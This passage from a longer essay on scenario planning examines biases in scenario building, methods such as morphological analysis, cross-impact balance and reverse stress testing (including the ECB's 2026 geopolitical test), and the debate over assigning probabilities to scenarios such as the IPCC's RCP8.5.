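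Groups also tend to build scenarios from whatever is on their minds. Wright and Goodwin cite O'Brien's finding that participants regularly emphasised economic factors such as interest and exchange rates. Current media concerns, such as terrorism, tend to turn up in scenarios too. O'Brien calls this "future myopia". Scenarios can also cover too narrow a range of numbers. Wright and Goodwin imagine a set in which economic growth ranges from −1 to 4 per cent, and ask how anyone could be sure that this covers the possibilities. In 2020 the British economy shrank by about a tenth, well below that range.

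In *Has the COVID‐19 crisis changed our relationship to the future?*, Jahel, Bourgeois and colleagues (2021) collected 83 scenarios of the "world after" that people produced between March and June 2020. About 30 per cent of the source texts used a 2×2 matrix. Continued economic growth was the central value in 60 per cent of the scenarios, although Jahel and colleagues had expected the shock to make writers more inventive. In 32 of the 83, the economy returned, quickly or slowly, towards something like its pre-pandemic state.

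That was a reasonable guess, since most economies were growing again in 2021. The 60 per cent figure suggests that living through a shock is not enough to make people imagine another. It does not show that individual sets were narrow, because a set of four could contain two or three growth scenarios and still include a collapse.

Cairns and Wright (2020), in *A reflection on the mass production of scenarios in response to COVID‐19*, asked whether such scenarios were merely artifacts of the very recent past. Organisations that meant their scenarios to be more than that had good reason to keep them up to date. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, examined 213 scenarios from the first wave and found that only five of 43 organisations revisited their scenarios before the wave ended. One of the five, PricewaterhouseCoopers, updated its data in June but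 reprinted its two May scenarios word for word.

Professionals also rely on what is familiar to them. Two researchers observed futurists in Dutch government planning agencies from 2001 to 2005 (van Asselt, Mesman and van 't Klooster, 2007, *Dealing with prognostic uncertainty*). The futurists used past experience as an anchor and sometimes treated official policy as settled fact. In one recorded conversation about poorly understood health effects, a futurist proposed relying on the European norm. When a colleague objected that this didn't solve the problem, the first replied that "we have got rid of that very large uncertainty".

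In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart (2020) find a "continuity bias" in the global scenarios behind climate and biodiversity policy. They attribute it partly to a preference for futures that are easy to express in mathematics, and partly to decision-makers' preference for conventional ones. A group could abandon the 2×2 matrix and still have both preferences, so the matrix is only part of the problem.

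### Whether "plausible" widens anybody's thinking

Defenders of intuitive logics answer the charge of narrowness by saying that they ask for plausible outcomes instead of probable ones so that people will look beyond past frequencies. This works only if people judge plausibility by something other than the past, and Derbyshire and colleagues doubt that they do. They cite a study in which participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by their own past experience.

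To test the point, they recruited 264 people with university degrees or equivalent qualifications through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After a short training session, each participant worked through two subjects, deaths from COVID-19 in England and the median British house price. For each subject, participants saw a neutral cluster of driving forces and the latest figure, then a version of the cluster leading to a high outcome and another leading to a low one. Some clusters were simple and others more complex.

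The participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months ahead or house prices a year ahead. The request differed between participants only in whether it used the word "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" to describe the values. The table shows the average gap between the high and low answers.

| Prompt | Monthly deaths, simple cluster | Monthly deaths, complex cluster | House price, simple cluster | House price, complex cluster |
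|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 5,123 | 5,172 | £66,413 | £85,378 |
| Plausible | 4,032 | 10,739 | £100,123 | £82,857 |
| Surprising | 39,935 | 10,120 | £174,251 | £212,619 |

For house prices, "surprising" produced about twice the range that "plausible" did, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

The COVID-19 result is much less reliable. It depends on the simple cluster, where the average range was 39,935 deaths and the standard deviation was 124,269. With only about 44 people in that group, a few very large answers must have pulled the average up. With the complex cluster, "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible". Derbyshire and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted and so halve the p-value. Their comparison of "surprising" with "plausible" for deaths gave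 p = 0.03. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Asking for "plausible" outcomes widened people's ranges little more than asking for "probable" ones. For deaths, the difference was not significant. For house prices, the average range was about £91,000 in the "plausible" clusters and £76,000 in the "probable" ones, a difference that was significant only on a one-tailed test. This weakens the case for relying on the word "plausible" to stretch people's thinking. It doesn't prove that the two words mean the same to people, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect and could easily have missed a small one.

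A questionnaire at the end of the experiment leaves the same doubt. Participants rated statements about what makes an outcome surprising, plausible or probable, depending on their group. Ratings of likelihood and of a good causal story went together in the "surprising" group, but not in the other two. People can apparently tell a likely outcome from one with a convincing story, even though they give similar numbers when asked for one or the other.

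The participants were also unlike the people who usually build scenarios. They were not specialists in epidemics or housing, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes for £3. In a real exercise, experts and managers argue for hours or days, and the group might talk someone out of an extreme value or into a more extreme one. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that a full-scale test would need several hundred knowledgeable people working in comparable teams for days.

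A bigger worry is that a wide range may not mean good preparation. People asked for a surprising number can be expected to give a more extreme one, since that is close to what the word means. The researchers did not score the ranges against what happened, and a range can be too wide to be useful for planning. The prompt also changed people's answers only along a scale that someone else had chosen. A person asked for a surprising number of deaths may think of a larger number, but the question gives them no reason to think of a cyberattack.

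### Putting surprises back in

Changing one word takes no extra effort, so a group could reasonably ask for surprising outcomes in stage four even on this evidence. The economist George Shackle's theory of potential surprise is a precursor of the idea. Asking for surprising outcomes should help most when the danger is an extreme value of something the group already measures, such as deaths, prices or water levels.

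Looking further back may also help. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, argue that intuitive logics needs more historical analysis, because history shows how change comes about. This can be compatible with the complaint that "plausible" ties people to the past, because the past they consult is often just the last few years. Ridgway's colleagues, for example, could have looked back to 1904, when Japan opened its war with Russia by attacking the Russian fleet at Port Arthur without declaring war.

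A more common remedy is the wildcard, a sudden, high-impact event that planners add to an exercise. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using The Future* (2025) recommends wildcards for stress-testing plans and exposing blind spots. The health authority could add a failure of every hospital computer to the third week of its mildest scenario. Its managers would find out whether the wards can work on paper, an ability that would also be useful after a flood or a power cut.

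The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) argues that wildcards serve short-term planning better than the 2×2 matrix does. Its examples include a solar flare that wipes out satellite communications, a large synthetic biology accident, and quantum computers that break ordinary encryption. The article does not test whether wildcards improve planning. Its examples were also familiar from the press, so a list of wildcards can depend on the news as much as a list of driving forces does.

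Wright and Goodwin suggest keeping such events out of the scenarios, since forcing a meteor strike into a causal story spoils it. Instead, a group can list the events separately by brainstorming, consulting specialists, or having one team play an adversary who wants to do the organisation as much damage as possible. The group then filters the list by perceived likelihood and impact. This filtering brings back the judgements of likelihood that scenarios were supposed to avoid, and a group that thinks an event nearly impossible will exclude it again. Wright and Goodwin also concede that no organisation can prepare for everything on such a list.

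Outsiders might notice what insiders take for granted, so practitioners in the Shell tradition invite "remarkable people", who hold unusual or contradictory views about the main uncertainties. The bank exercise that missed the sub-prime crisis included no such people. But Wright and Goodwin describe the use of these guests as unstructured and unevaluated. Choosing them for expertise alone may not be enough. *Using the scenario method in the context of health and health care*, a review of health scenarios, warns that some experts favour well-known developments and reject anything too unorthodox.

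Outsiders can also be too far from the problem. Crawford and Wright found that 77 per cent of the COVID-19 scenarios in their sample came from authors working at a distance from the organisations and people concerned, mostly consultants. Only five publications had involved decision-makers. Consultancies may publish more of their work than other organisations do, so the share among all scenarios, including unpublished ones, could be lower. Still, outsiders can challenge decision-makers only if both take part in the discussion.

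In devil's advocacy, existing participants raise the objections. In the version from Wright and colleagues, four sub-groups with differing perspectives each develop one of the four scenarios and present it to the rest. Each sub-group then criticises the other three scenarios or, in a variant called dialectical inquiry, proposes different ways they could develop. The sub-groups revise their own scenarios in response, and outsiders may also criticise the results.

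Researchers have studied both techniques extensively, but Wright and Goodwin point out that the studies measured how much value people thought the techniques added to decisions, not whether the forecasts behind those decisions became more accurate. The sub-groups also begin to criticise only after the axes are fixed, so a critic can attack the story about the resistant variant but will probably not ask why no story centres on the computers. Wright and Goodwin propose a worksheet with questions such as what the scenarios leave out and what they play down. The health authority would do better to answer those questions in stage five, before it chooses its axes.

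## Building scenarios by combining conditions or working back from failure

The health authority's 2×2 matrix left out a month in which a resistant variant spreads and the hospital computers fail, because the group had to choose two axes before writing any scenarios. Analysts can avoid missing such combinations by listing them all and removing the impossible ones, by judging how each development affects the others, or by assuming a collapse and looking for its causes. These methods usually take more work than group storytelling, and the results are duller to read.

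### Listing every combination

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine. Analysts choose the factors that matter and give each one a few states that exclude one another. Any choice of one state per factor is a possible scenario. The health authority could give its five clusters three states each:

| Factor | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
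|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Keep working | Weaken slowly | Fail against a new variant |
| Public cooperation | Lasts | Fades after a few weeks | Never starts |
| Nurses | Most stay | Some leave | Large numbers leave |
| Budget | Grows | Stays flat | Shrinks |
| Computers | Keep running | Fail for a day | Fail for weeks |

This gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. The group can shorten the list without reading it all by ruling out pairs of states that can't occur together. Five factors form ten pairs, each with nine pairs of states, so the group makes 90 judgements. Each pair of states appears in 27 combinations, because the other three factors can take any of their states. If the group decides that a growing budget rules out a mass departure of nurses, 216 combinations remain. If it also decides that nurses won't leave in large numbers while the vaccines keep working, 198 remain, because the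 first decision already removed 9 of the 27 combinations that contain the second pair.

The saving is larger for bigger problems. Ten factors with three states each have 59,049 combinations but need only 405 pair judgements.

The variant and the computer failure both stay on the list because nothing prevents them from happening together. This approach has an advantage over ranking clusters by uncertainty, because a group that trusts its computers can keep the failure on the list just by admitting that it's possible.

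But the strikes are easy to get wrong, and both strikes above are doubtful. Exhausted nurses may leave whatever happens to the budget, and they may leave after a bad wave even though the vaccines still work. A group should strike out only impossible pairs, because striking out a pair that merely seems unlikely discards 27 possible shocks.

Checking pairs can also leave in impossible combinations. A hospital might be able to run full coronavirus wards and its normal programme of operations, or do either with a fifth of its nurses missing, but not manage all three conditions at once. Somebody still has to choose a handful of scenarios from the 198, and the list doesn't show which would do the most damage.

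### Asking how one event changes the chance of another

Cross-impact analysis covers the connections between events that a plain list leaves out. Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966. Its first version was a card game called Future, in which players rolled a special die to see whether each event happened, and earlier events changed the odds of later ones.

In the full method, analysts choose perhaps 10 to 40 events and estimate the probability of each. Then, for every pair, they estimate how likely one event would be if the other had happened. They check these estimates for contradictions and simulate the events many times on a computer to see which combinations occur.

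Suppose the health authority's experts give a 10 per cent chance that a resistant variant arrives this winter (event A) and a 20 per cent chance that a fifth of the nurses are off sick at once (event B). Nurses catch the variant too, so the experts think that B would have a 60 per cent chance if A happened. The chance of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

If the two events were independent, the probability of both occurring would be 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A planner who assumed this would understate that probability by a factor of three, the same mistake as assuming that a power plant's main and backup pumps fail independently. The remaining probabilities can be found by subtraction.

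| | Many nurses sick | Few nurses sick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant variant | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| No resistant variant | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The experts' earlier answers fix the chance of mass sickness without the variant at 0.14 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.16. If an expert instead says 0.2, repeating the overall figure, the overall chance would come to 0.24, which contradicts those answers. The earlier answers also fix the chance that the variant is present when many nurses are sick at 0.06 ÷ 0.2, or 0.3. Checks like these can show that a set of opinions is inconsistent, but they can't show that 0.1 was a good estimate for the chance of the variant.

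The method also gets less informative as compound shocks involve more events. Suppose that three events each have a 10 per cent chance and that any two of them have a 5 per cent chance of happening together. The chance of all three could then be anything from zero to 5 per cent. To produce a single number, the analysts or their software must make a further assumption about the combination that most worries the analysts. The workload also grows quickly. Forty events need 1,560 conditional probabilities, and most experts will give less thought to the later ones.

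### Replacing probabilities with strengths of influence

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balance in 2006 for systems that people can describe only in words. Analysts list factors and the possible states of each, as in morphological analysis. They then score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, typically from −3 to +3. The scores come from experts, stakeholders or published research, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart centre that developed the method. Software tests every combination of states and keeps those whose states support one another.

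A small example with invented scores has three factors with two states each. The wards cope or are overwhelmed, the nurses stay or leave, and the computers run or fail.

| Condition | Push towards overwhelmed wards | Push towards nurses leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses leave | +2 | |
| Nurses stay | −2 | |
| Computers fail | +3 | 0 |
| Computers run | 0 | 0 |
| Wards are overwhelmed | | +2 |
| Wards cope | | −2 |

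Opposite states get opposite scores, and nothing in the example influences the computers. In one combination, the computers fail, the nurses stay and the wards cope. The computer failure adds 3 to the score for "overwhelmed" and the nurses staying subtracts 2, which leaves +1 for "overwhelmed" and −1 for "cope". The software rejects this combination because "overwhelmed" scores higher, meaning the wards would not go on coping.

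Three of the eight combinations remain. In the first, everything works. In the second, the computers run, but nurses leave because the wards are overwhelmed, which keeps the wards overwhelmed. In the third, the computers fail and the same cycle occurs. The group has learned, without estimating any probabilities, that no stable future combines a computer failure with coping wards.

Weimer-Jehle (2023), *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, illustrates the method with an invented country that has 486 combinations, ten of which are consistent. Real applications can be much larger. In *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, describes how it is applying the method to a "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems feed one another. Its model has ten systems with three to five states each, which gives between 59,049 and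 almost ten million combinations to test.

There is some evidence that the method finds futures that experts have neglected. In 2012, Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied it to the forty greenhouse-gas scenarios that the UN climate panel had published in 2000 and found that the set under-represented highly carbon-intensive development. But that is a slow trend, and the method suits slow trends better than shocks.

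The software looks for stable combinations, but a shock is often unstable. In the hospital example, it rejects the future in which the computers fail, the wards are overwhelmed and the nurses are still there, because overworked nurses eventually leave. Yet that combination describes the first week of the crisis, which the hospitals have to get through before anything else. An epidemic may have no stable combination at all. This happens if people obey restrictions when the disease is severe, which makes it mild, and then grow careless, which makes it severe again. Analysts who keep only consistent scenarios would then have none to plan for.

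To account for surprises, Weimer-Jehle adds a wildcard, such as a global economic crisis, to the matrix and checks which scenarios remain consistent under its influence. This can show where a shock would lead, but only for shocks that someone has already thought of.

Bunn and co-authors (2022) raise a separate objection in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. A risk assessment should usually err on the high side, and they consider cross-impact methods without probabilities problematic for this reason. The worry seems justified, because discarding a combination as inconsistent gives it no weight, and the assessment comes out too low if that combination can happen after all. They propose a version in which experts can make several kinds of probabilistic statement about events and the links between them. This suits a safety engineer with some data better than a planner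 who has none.

### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts with a given level of damage and looks for scenarios that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and calculates the damage. Banking supervisors have recommended reverse stress tests since at least 2009, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, issued guidance telling banks to work back from outcomes such as insolvency to their possible causes.

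The same reasoning works for hospitals. Suppose the region has 1,000 staffed beds and 900 patients on an ordinary winter day, and that ten beds close for every 1 per cent of nurses who are absent. The hospitals run out of beds when

extra patients + 10 × (percentage of nurses absent) > 100

A surge of 101 patients would overwhelm the hospitals, and so would the absence of 11 per cent of the nurses. The hospitals could absorb 60 extra patients or the absence of 5 per cent of the nurses, but not both together. Knowing these thresholds, the planners can ask what would add patients and remove nurses at the same time. A resistant variant would do this, and so would a week of heavy snow, which causes falls and keeps staff at home. Snow wasn't among the authority's driving forces, but planners can find it this way without first judging it important.

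Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, turn this search into mathematics for banks. If *s* is a scenario, *f*(*s*) its likelihood and *R*(*s*) the bank's capital ratio in that scenario, they look for the scenario that

maximises *f*(*s*) subject to *R*(*s*) ≤ *R*\*

where *R*\* is the ratio at which they count the bank as being in severe distress. The answer is the most probable way for the bank to get into that much trouble. They also collect scenarios that are nearly as probable, because these may tell quite different stories.

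The search requires the likelihood *f*, including how often shocks strike together, and nobody has that information for wars and blockades. If the assumed distribution treats two connected shocks as independent, the search will underestimate how likely they are to happen together, as the planner did by multiplying 0.1 by 0.2. Policy analysts run a related computer search for futures in which a policy fails, and they can do this without assuming probabilities.

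The paper's threshold formula also has a problem. Hurlin and colleagues want to match a fall of 300 basis points, or three percentage points, in the capital ratio, but their formula multiplies the starting ratio by 0.97. For a bank that starts at 16 per cent, this puts the threshold at 15.52 per cent instead of 13. The search still works with the right number, but anyone who copied the formula would test for a much milder failure.

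### The European Central Bank's test of 110 banks

The 300 basis points come from an exercise on geopolitical risk that the European Central Bank (ECB) ran in 2026. The ECB (2025) announced it on 12 December for the 110 banks it supervises directly. Every bank was given the same failure and had to work out what could cause it at that bank.

The failure was a fall of at least 300 basis points in the bank's CET1 ratio, which is its highest-quality capital (mainly common shares and retained profits) divided by its risk-weighted assets. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the last 15 to 20 years had a median fall of about 225 to 250 basis points, so the target was somewhat worse than a typical crisis. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall.

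Banks could name up to five trigger events. They had to trace the effects through financial markets, the wider economy, and threats to safety and security such as cyberattacks. They could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would step in with new support. They also had to work out the effect on their liquidity, meaning their ability to pay what they owe on time, and say what they would do about the losses.

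The scenarios varied widely, with wars, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks among the most common triggers. The ECB (2026) took this variety as a sign that banks could fit a stress test to their own business.

In late February 2026, less than three months after the ECB set the exercise, war in Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and threatened the world's energy supply. About a quarter of the banks' scenarios explicitly included a Middle East conflict with a closure of the strait. Central Banking's *Crisis?* reports that ECB officials felt vindicated, but that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. The share is hard to interpret because the ECB does not say how many of those banks chose the closure before it happened. Banks that left it out did not fail the test, since the ECB had asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank rather than the most likely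 one. No comparison group of banks did an ordinary stress test, so we can't tell whether working backwards made anyone more likely to think of Hormuz.

The flaws the ECB found in the banks' reasoning are more informative. Some banks needed larger shocks than others to lose the required capital. A bank that needs an implausibly severe shock may be safe, or its models may be too insensitive to adverse conditions. Several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity despite the large capital loss, although the two have tended to occur together in past crises. The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares easily sold assets with the cash likely to leave in a 30-day crisis, fell from 186 to 163 per cent, still above the legal minimum of 100.

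In their rescue plans, about 59 per cent of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends, half would reduce or stop new business, and 40 per cent would sell loan portfolios or other assets. A bank can sell assets at a good price when it is the only seller, but if forty banks sell in the same month, prices fall and each raises less than it expected. This problem was hard for any one bank to see, but the ECB could see it because it had all 110 submissions.

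The exercise did not put a price on insurance against such losses, and a bank that knows what would ruin it still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Grünbichler (2026), in *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market could set that price, and that no such market exists.

### Which method finds compound shocks

The month with both a resistant variant and a cyberattack is a fair test, because either event could happen without the other.

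| Method | What the analysts must have listed | What happens to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | Both dangers, as states of factors | It stays on the list, with nothing to mark it out from some 200 others |
| Cross-impact analysis | Both events, their probabilities and the link between them | It gets a probability, which will be very small if the experts see no link |
| Cross-impact balance | Both dangers and their influence on everything else | It survives if the resulting situation is stable |
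| Reverse stress test | The failure, and the ways in which patients, staff and equipment contribute to it | It turns up if somebody asks what could add patients and close beds at once |

Reverse stress testing looks like the best place to start, mostly because it avoids the objection that a shock is too improbable to consider. Ridgway's colleagues dismissed his war game, but they would have found it harder to dismiss a question that assumed the loss, such as what could put most of the battleships out of action in one morning. The method also allows for failures caused by several moderate shocks together, which is how the hospitals ran out of beds with 60 extra patients.

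People working back from failure may stop at the first story that does enough damage. A bank that can reach 300 basis points with a trade war, for example, doesn't have to look for other causes. The health authority could guard against this by using the bed formula to define failure and a morphological list to work through the ways it could happen. Cross-impact balance is worth the extra work when the factors reinforce one another, as overwhelmed wards and departing nurses do, and cross-impact probabilities are worth it when there are records to base them on.

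All four methods are exhaustive only within what the analysts wrote down. A danger that isn't one of the fifteen states appears in none of the 243 combinations. National risk registers, governments' lists of the main dangers they plan for, can help fill gaps. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) suggests giving a probability to a "something else" scenario when a list may be incomplete. The listed scenarios' probabilities then don't have to add up to 100%, but planners still can't stockpile for a danger they haven't identified.

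Analysts running a reverse stress test can also leave out the failure that matters. The ECB specified a loss of capital as the failure and treated liquidity as a consequence to report. The American lender Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. A bank that looked only for ways to lose three percentage points of capital over a year could easily miss a run that fast.

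## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities

The health authority now has 198 combinations of conditions and a formula for when its beds run out. It can't prepare for all of them, and a probability for each would help it choose. Planners in the Shell tradition refuse to assign probabilities, partly because rare shocks are hard to estimate, but also for other reasons.

### The case for leaving numbers out

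Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde write in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that Shell avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because they presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. The probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. If the authority gives 60 per cent to an ordinary winter, 25 to severe influenza and 15 to a resistant variant, it has left no probability for a cyberattack that nobody listed. Over twenty years people invent things and change their minds, so planners who avoid probabilities think that no list can be complete.

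Another objection comes from Michael Jefferson, once Shell's chief economist, who recalled that probabilities made people less willing to examine futures that looked unlikely but could do great damage. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, relays this as Shell's reason for leaving probabilities out. Millett reports the argument that assigning probabilities spoils team-building, because teams can agree on a set of plausible scenarios but rarely on how probable each one is. That seems a poor reason to omit them, because if the authority's doctors and managers disagree tenfold about the chance of a new variant, the person who sets the budget ought to know.

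A probability can also obscure how little is known. Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde borrow an example in which Miss Julie considers bets on three tennis matches. She has studied both players in the first match and thinks they are evenly matched. She has never heard of either player in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She could give each player a 50 per cent chance in all three matches, but that figure would not show the differences in what she knows.

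### Shackle's potential surprise

The economist George Shackle wanted a measure without these faults, and proposed "potential surprise", which is how surprising an outcome would be to a decision-maker, given how they see the world today. It runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. Several rival outcomes can all score zero, and the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

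The table shows what happens when someone at the health authority thinks of a cyberattack halfway through the meeting. The numbers are invented, and surprise is scored from 0 to 10.

| Main problem this winter | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| Severe influenza | 25% | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| Resistant variant | 15% | 14% | 3 | 3 |
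| Cyberattack | Not listed | 8% | Not listed | 4 |

If a cyberattack is added to the list of scenarios and given a probability of 8 per cent, the other probabilities must fall to keep the total at 100 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about influenza. Shackle's surprise scores, which rate how surprising each scenario would be, can stay the same when a scenario is added. He thought this was closer to how people reason about an open future.

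The usual reply is to reserve some probability for "something else". If the authority had kept back 10 per cent, it could have given 8 of those points to the cyberattack and left the other figures unchanged. Derbyshire notes that Shackle was unimpressed, because planners who keep a reserve are only admitting that their list is incomplete. That admission is useful, but choosing the size of the reserve is a harder problem, since nobody at the meeting could have defended 10 per cent over 1 or 40.

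Shackle also held that probability doesn't suit "crucial decisions", which change the circumstances so much that they can never be repeated. Derbyshire's example is Shell's decision to reduce its refining capacity around the oil shocks of the 1970s. Shell could not run repeated trials to see how often such a cut succeeds. Derbyshire concludes that probabilistic reasoning is of no use for these decisions, which goes too far. Without trials, a planner can't calculate a frequency but can still hold a degree of belief, and one can check a forecaster's calibration across many unrelated one-off questions.

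A worse defect of potential surprise is that it hides the combined risk of many rare shocks. In Shackle's system, the surprise attached to "either A or B" is the smaller of the two separate surprises, so the occurrence of at least one of a hundred shocks is exactly as surprising as the least surprising of them. But if the shocks are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A government that rated each shock "very surprising" could not tell from those ratings that it should expect one.

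The measure also does not correct for a lack of imagination. An attack on Pearl Harbor would have astonished Ridgway's colleagues, so they would have given it a high surprise score and continued planning for other events.

### The case for supplying them

A budget forces people to compare risks. Suppose the authority can buy either extra oxygen, which would save 200 lives in a variant wave, or, for the same price, backup computers, which would save 50 lives in a long failure. The oxygen is the better purchase unless the computer failure is more than four times as likely as the wave. Even if the authority refuses to discuss probabilities, its purchase will make sense only under some of them.

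EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) makes the same complaint about climate scenarios. Without probabilities, policymakers can't tell remote possibilities from present dangers. Investors can't use the scenarios to price assets either, because an asset's price depends on the probability-weighted average of its possible payoffs.

Readers who are given no probability for a scenario tend to make one up, even when its likelihood is described in words. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes an exercise in which 23 NATO analysts turned such phrases into numbers, and their figures for "probable" ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. There is no reason to expect more agreement about "plausible".

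Treating all scenarios as equally likely also assigns them probabilities, though unintentionally. Two of the authority's four scenarios include a resistant variant, so this rule gives the variant a 50 per cent chance. If the group had used three levels of severity instead of two, with the variant only at the worst level, the rule would have given it a 33 per cent chance, even though the danger was the same.

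Millett also observed in his own projects that teams and executives told to treat scenarios equally drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which often reflect the company's culture and wishes. Asking for probabilities makes them consider likely futures they dislike and explain their judgements so that colleagues can object. People can also revise a stated probability when news arrives, which is difficult with a story.

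Millett and Jefferson could both be right. Assigning probabilities may lead managers to consider a likely future they would prefer to ignore, but it may also lead them to neglect an unlikely one that could ruin them. A group could get some of the benefits of both approaches by writing the scenarios and testing its plans before estimating probabilities.

Millett says scenarios should have probabilities when there is enough time and money, the team is comfortable with subjective probabilities, and the managers like numbers and understand their limits. This is sensible advice for a consultant choosing a method that a client will accept. It doesn't address whether the resulting probabilities are accurate, and Millett reports no scores for the ones his projects produced. He had also managed the development of the software that generated many of them.

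### The argument over the climate panel's scenarios

Climate researchers have argued publicly for 25 years about whether to give scenarios probabilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published forty emissions scenarios without probabilities. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* states that none of them is a most likely or "best-guess" scenario. It sorts them into four families and six groups, with one illustrative scenario for each group, and the IPCC describes these six as "equally sound".

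A hurried reader could easily take that to mean the six groups are equally likely. Each group would then have a probability of one sixth, including the one with the heaviest use of fossil fuels. But that group is one of three in its family, so a reader who treated the four families as equally likely would give it a third of a quarter, or one twelfth.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities, arguing that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) later summarised the dispute. Schneider and a team led by John Reilly predicted that without probabilities, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely. Reilly's team estimated a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 4.5°C for warming between 1990 and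 2100. Wigley and Raper used different methods and got 1.7 to 4.9°C.

In July 2001, two of the scenario authors, Grubler and Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should research all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Grubler and others later argued that there are good scientific reasons why nobody can determine objective probabilities for such outcomes. Unlike the weather, emissions in 2080 depend partly on what governments decide after reading the scenarios.

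Emissions scenarios probably have no objective probabilities, but that doesn't settle whether the people who built them should have published subjective ones. An engineer designing a reservoir has to pick a scenario even without published probabilities, and the scenario builders' guesses about emissions were probably better than the engineer's.

### How a worst case became business as usual

Schneider's prediction about users came true with RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, place it at around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world that makes no further effort to limit climate change. This doesn't mean there was a 10 per cent chance of something worse, because modellers don't draw their scenarios at random from the possible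 futures. Telling readers the percentile would still have warned them that RCP8.5 was extreme.

Many people presented the worst-case climate scenario as "business as usual", the most likely outcome without new policies. Hausfather and colleagues partly attributed this to poor communication between the energy modellers who develop scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. In Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, Hausfather warned that the mistake could encourage defeatism by making the problem look harder than it is. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely.

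Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy objected that RCP8.5 was the best choice for assessing risks up to 2050, partly because it tracked past emissions most closely, according to *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk* (2020). Their claim is compatible with the one they were answering, because a scenario can match emissions well for decades and still be a bad guide to 2100.

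We can't know whether publishing a probability would have prevented the misreading. People ignore numbers too, and the scenario was always intended as a high-end case. But its users had no estimate of how unlikely it was.

In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next IPCC reports left out emissions that high. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call them implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", so calling a scenario plausible is a judgement about its probability, though they don't state the threshold. They still decline to give probabilities, because the available methods depend on subjective judgements that the field doesn't share. Yet they expect people to judge their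 highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the ones in between.

Using one simple climate model, Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the seven new scenarios lead to between 1.6 and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous set. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old top scenario and the path of current policies to real progress, and the rest to the fact that the old scenario was never likely. This split is uncertain because it assumes that the world was heading for the average of the published no-policy scenarios.

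Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) points out that the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, does not develop or own the scenarios and had published no admission that its projections were wrong, contrary to what President Trump announced in May. Roger Pielke Jr., who has long campaigned against RCP8.5, makes a more substantial criticism in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026). He complains that the designers released no formal analysis to show that their new top scenario is "as high as plausible". He finds its coal use extreme but plausible, but doubts its assumption that energy becomes cleaner at the historical rate until 2050, then stops improving and even becomes slightly dirtier.

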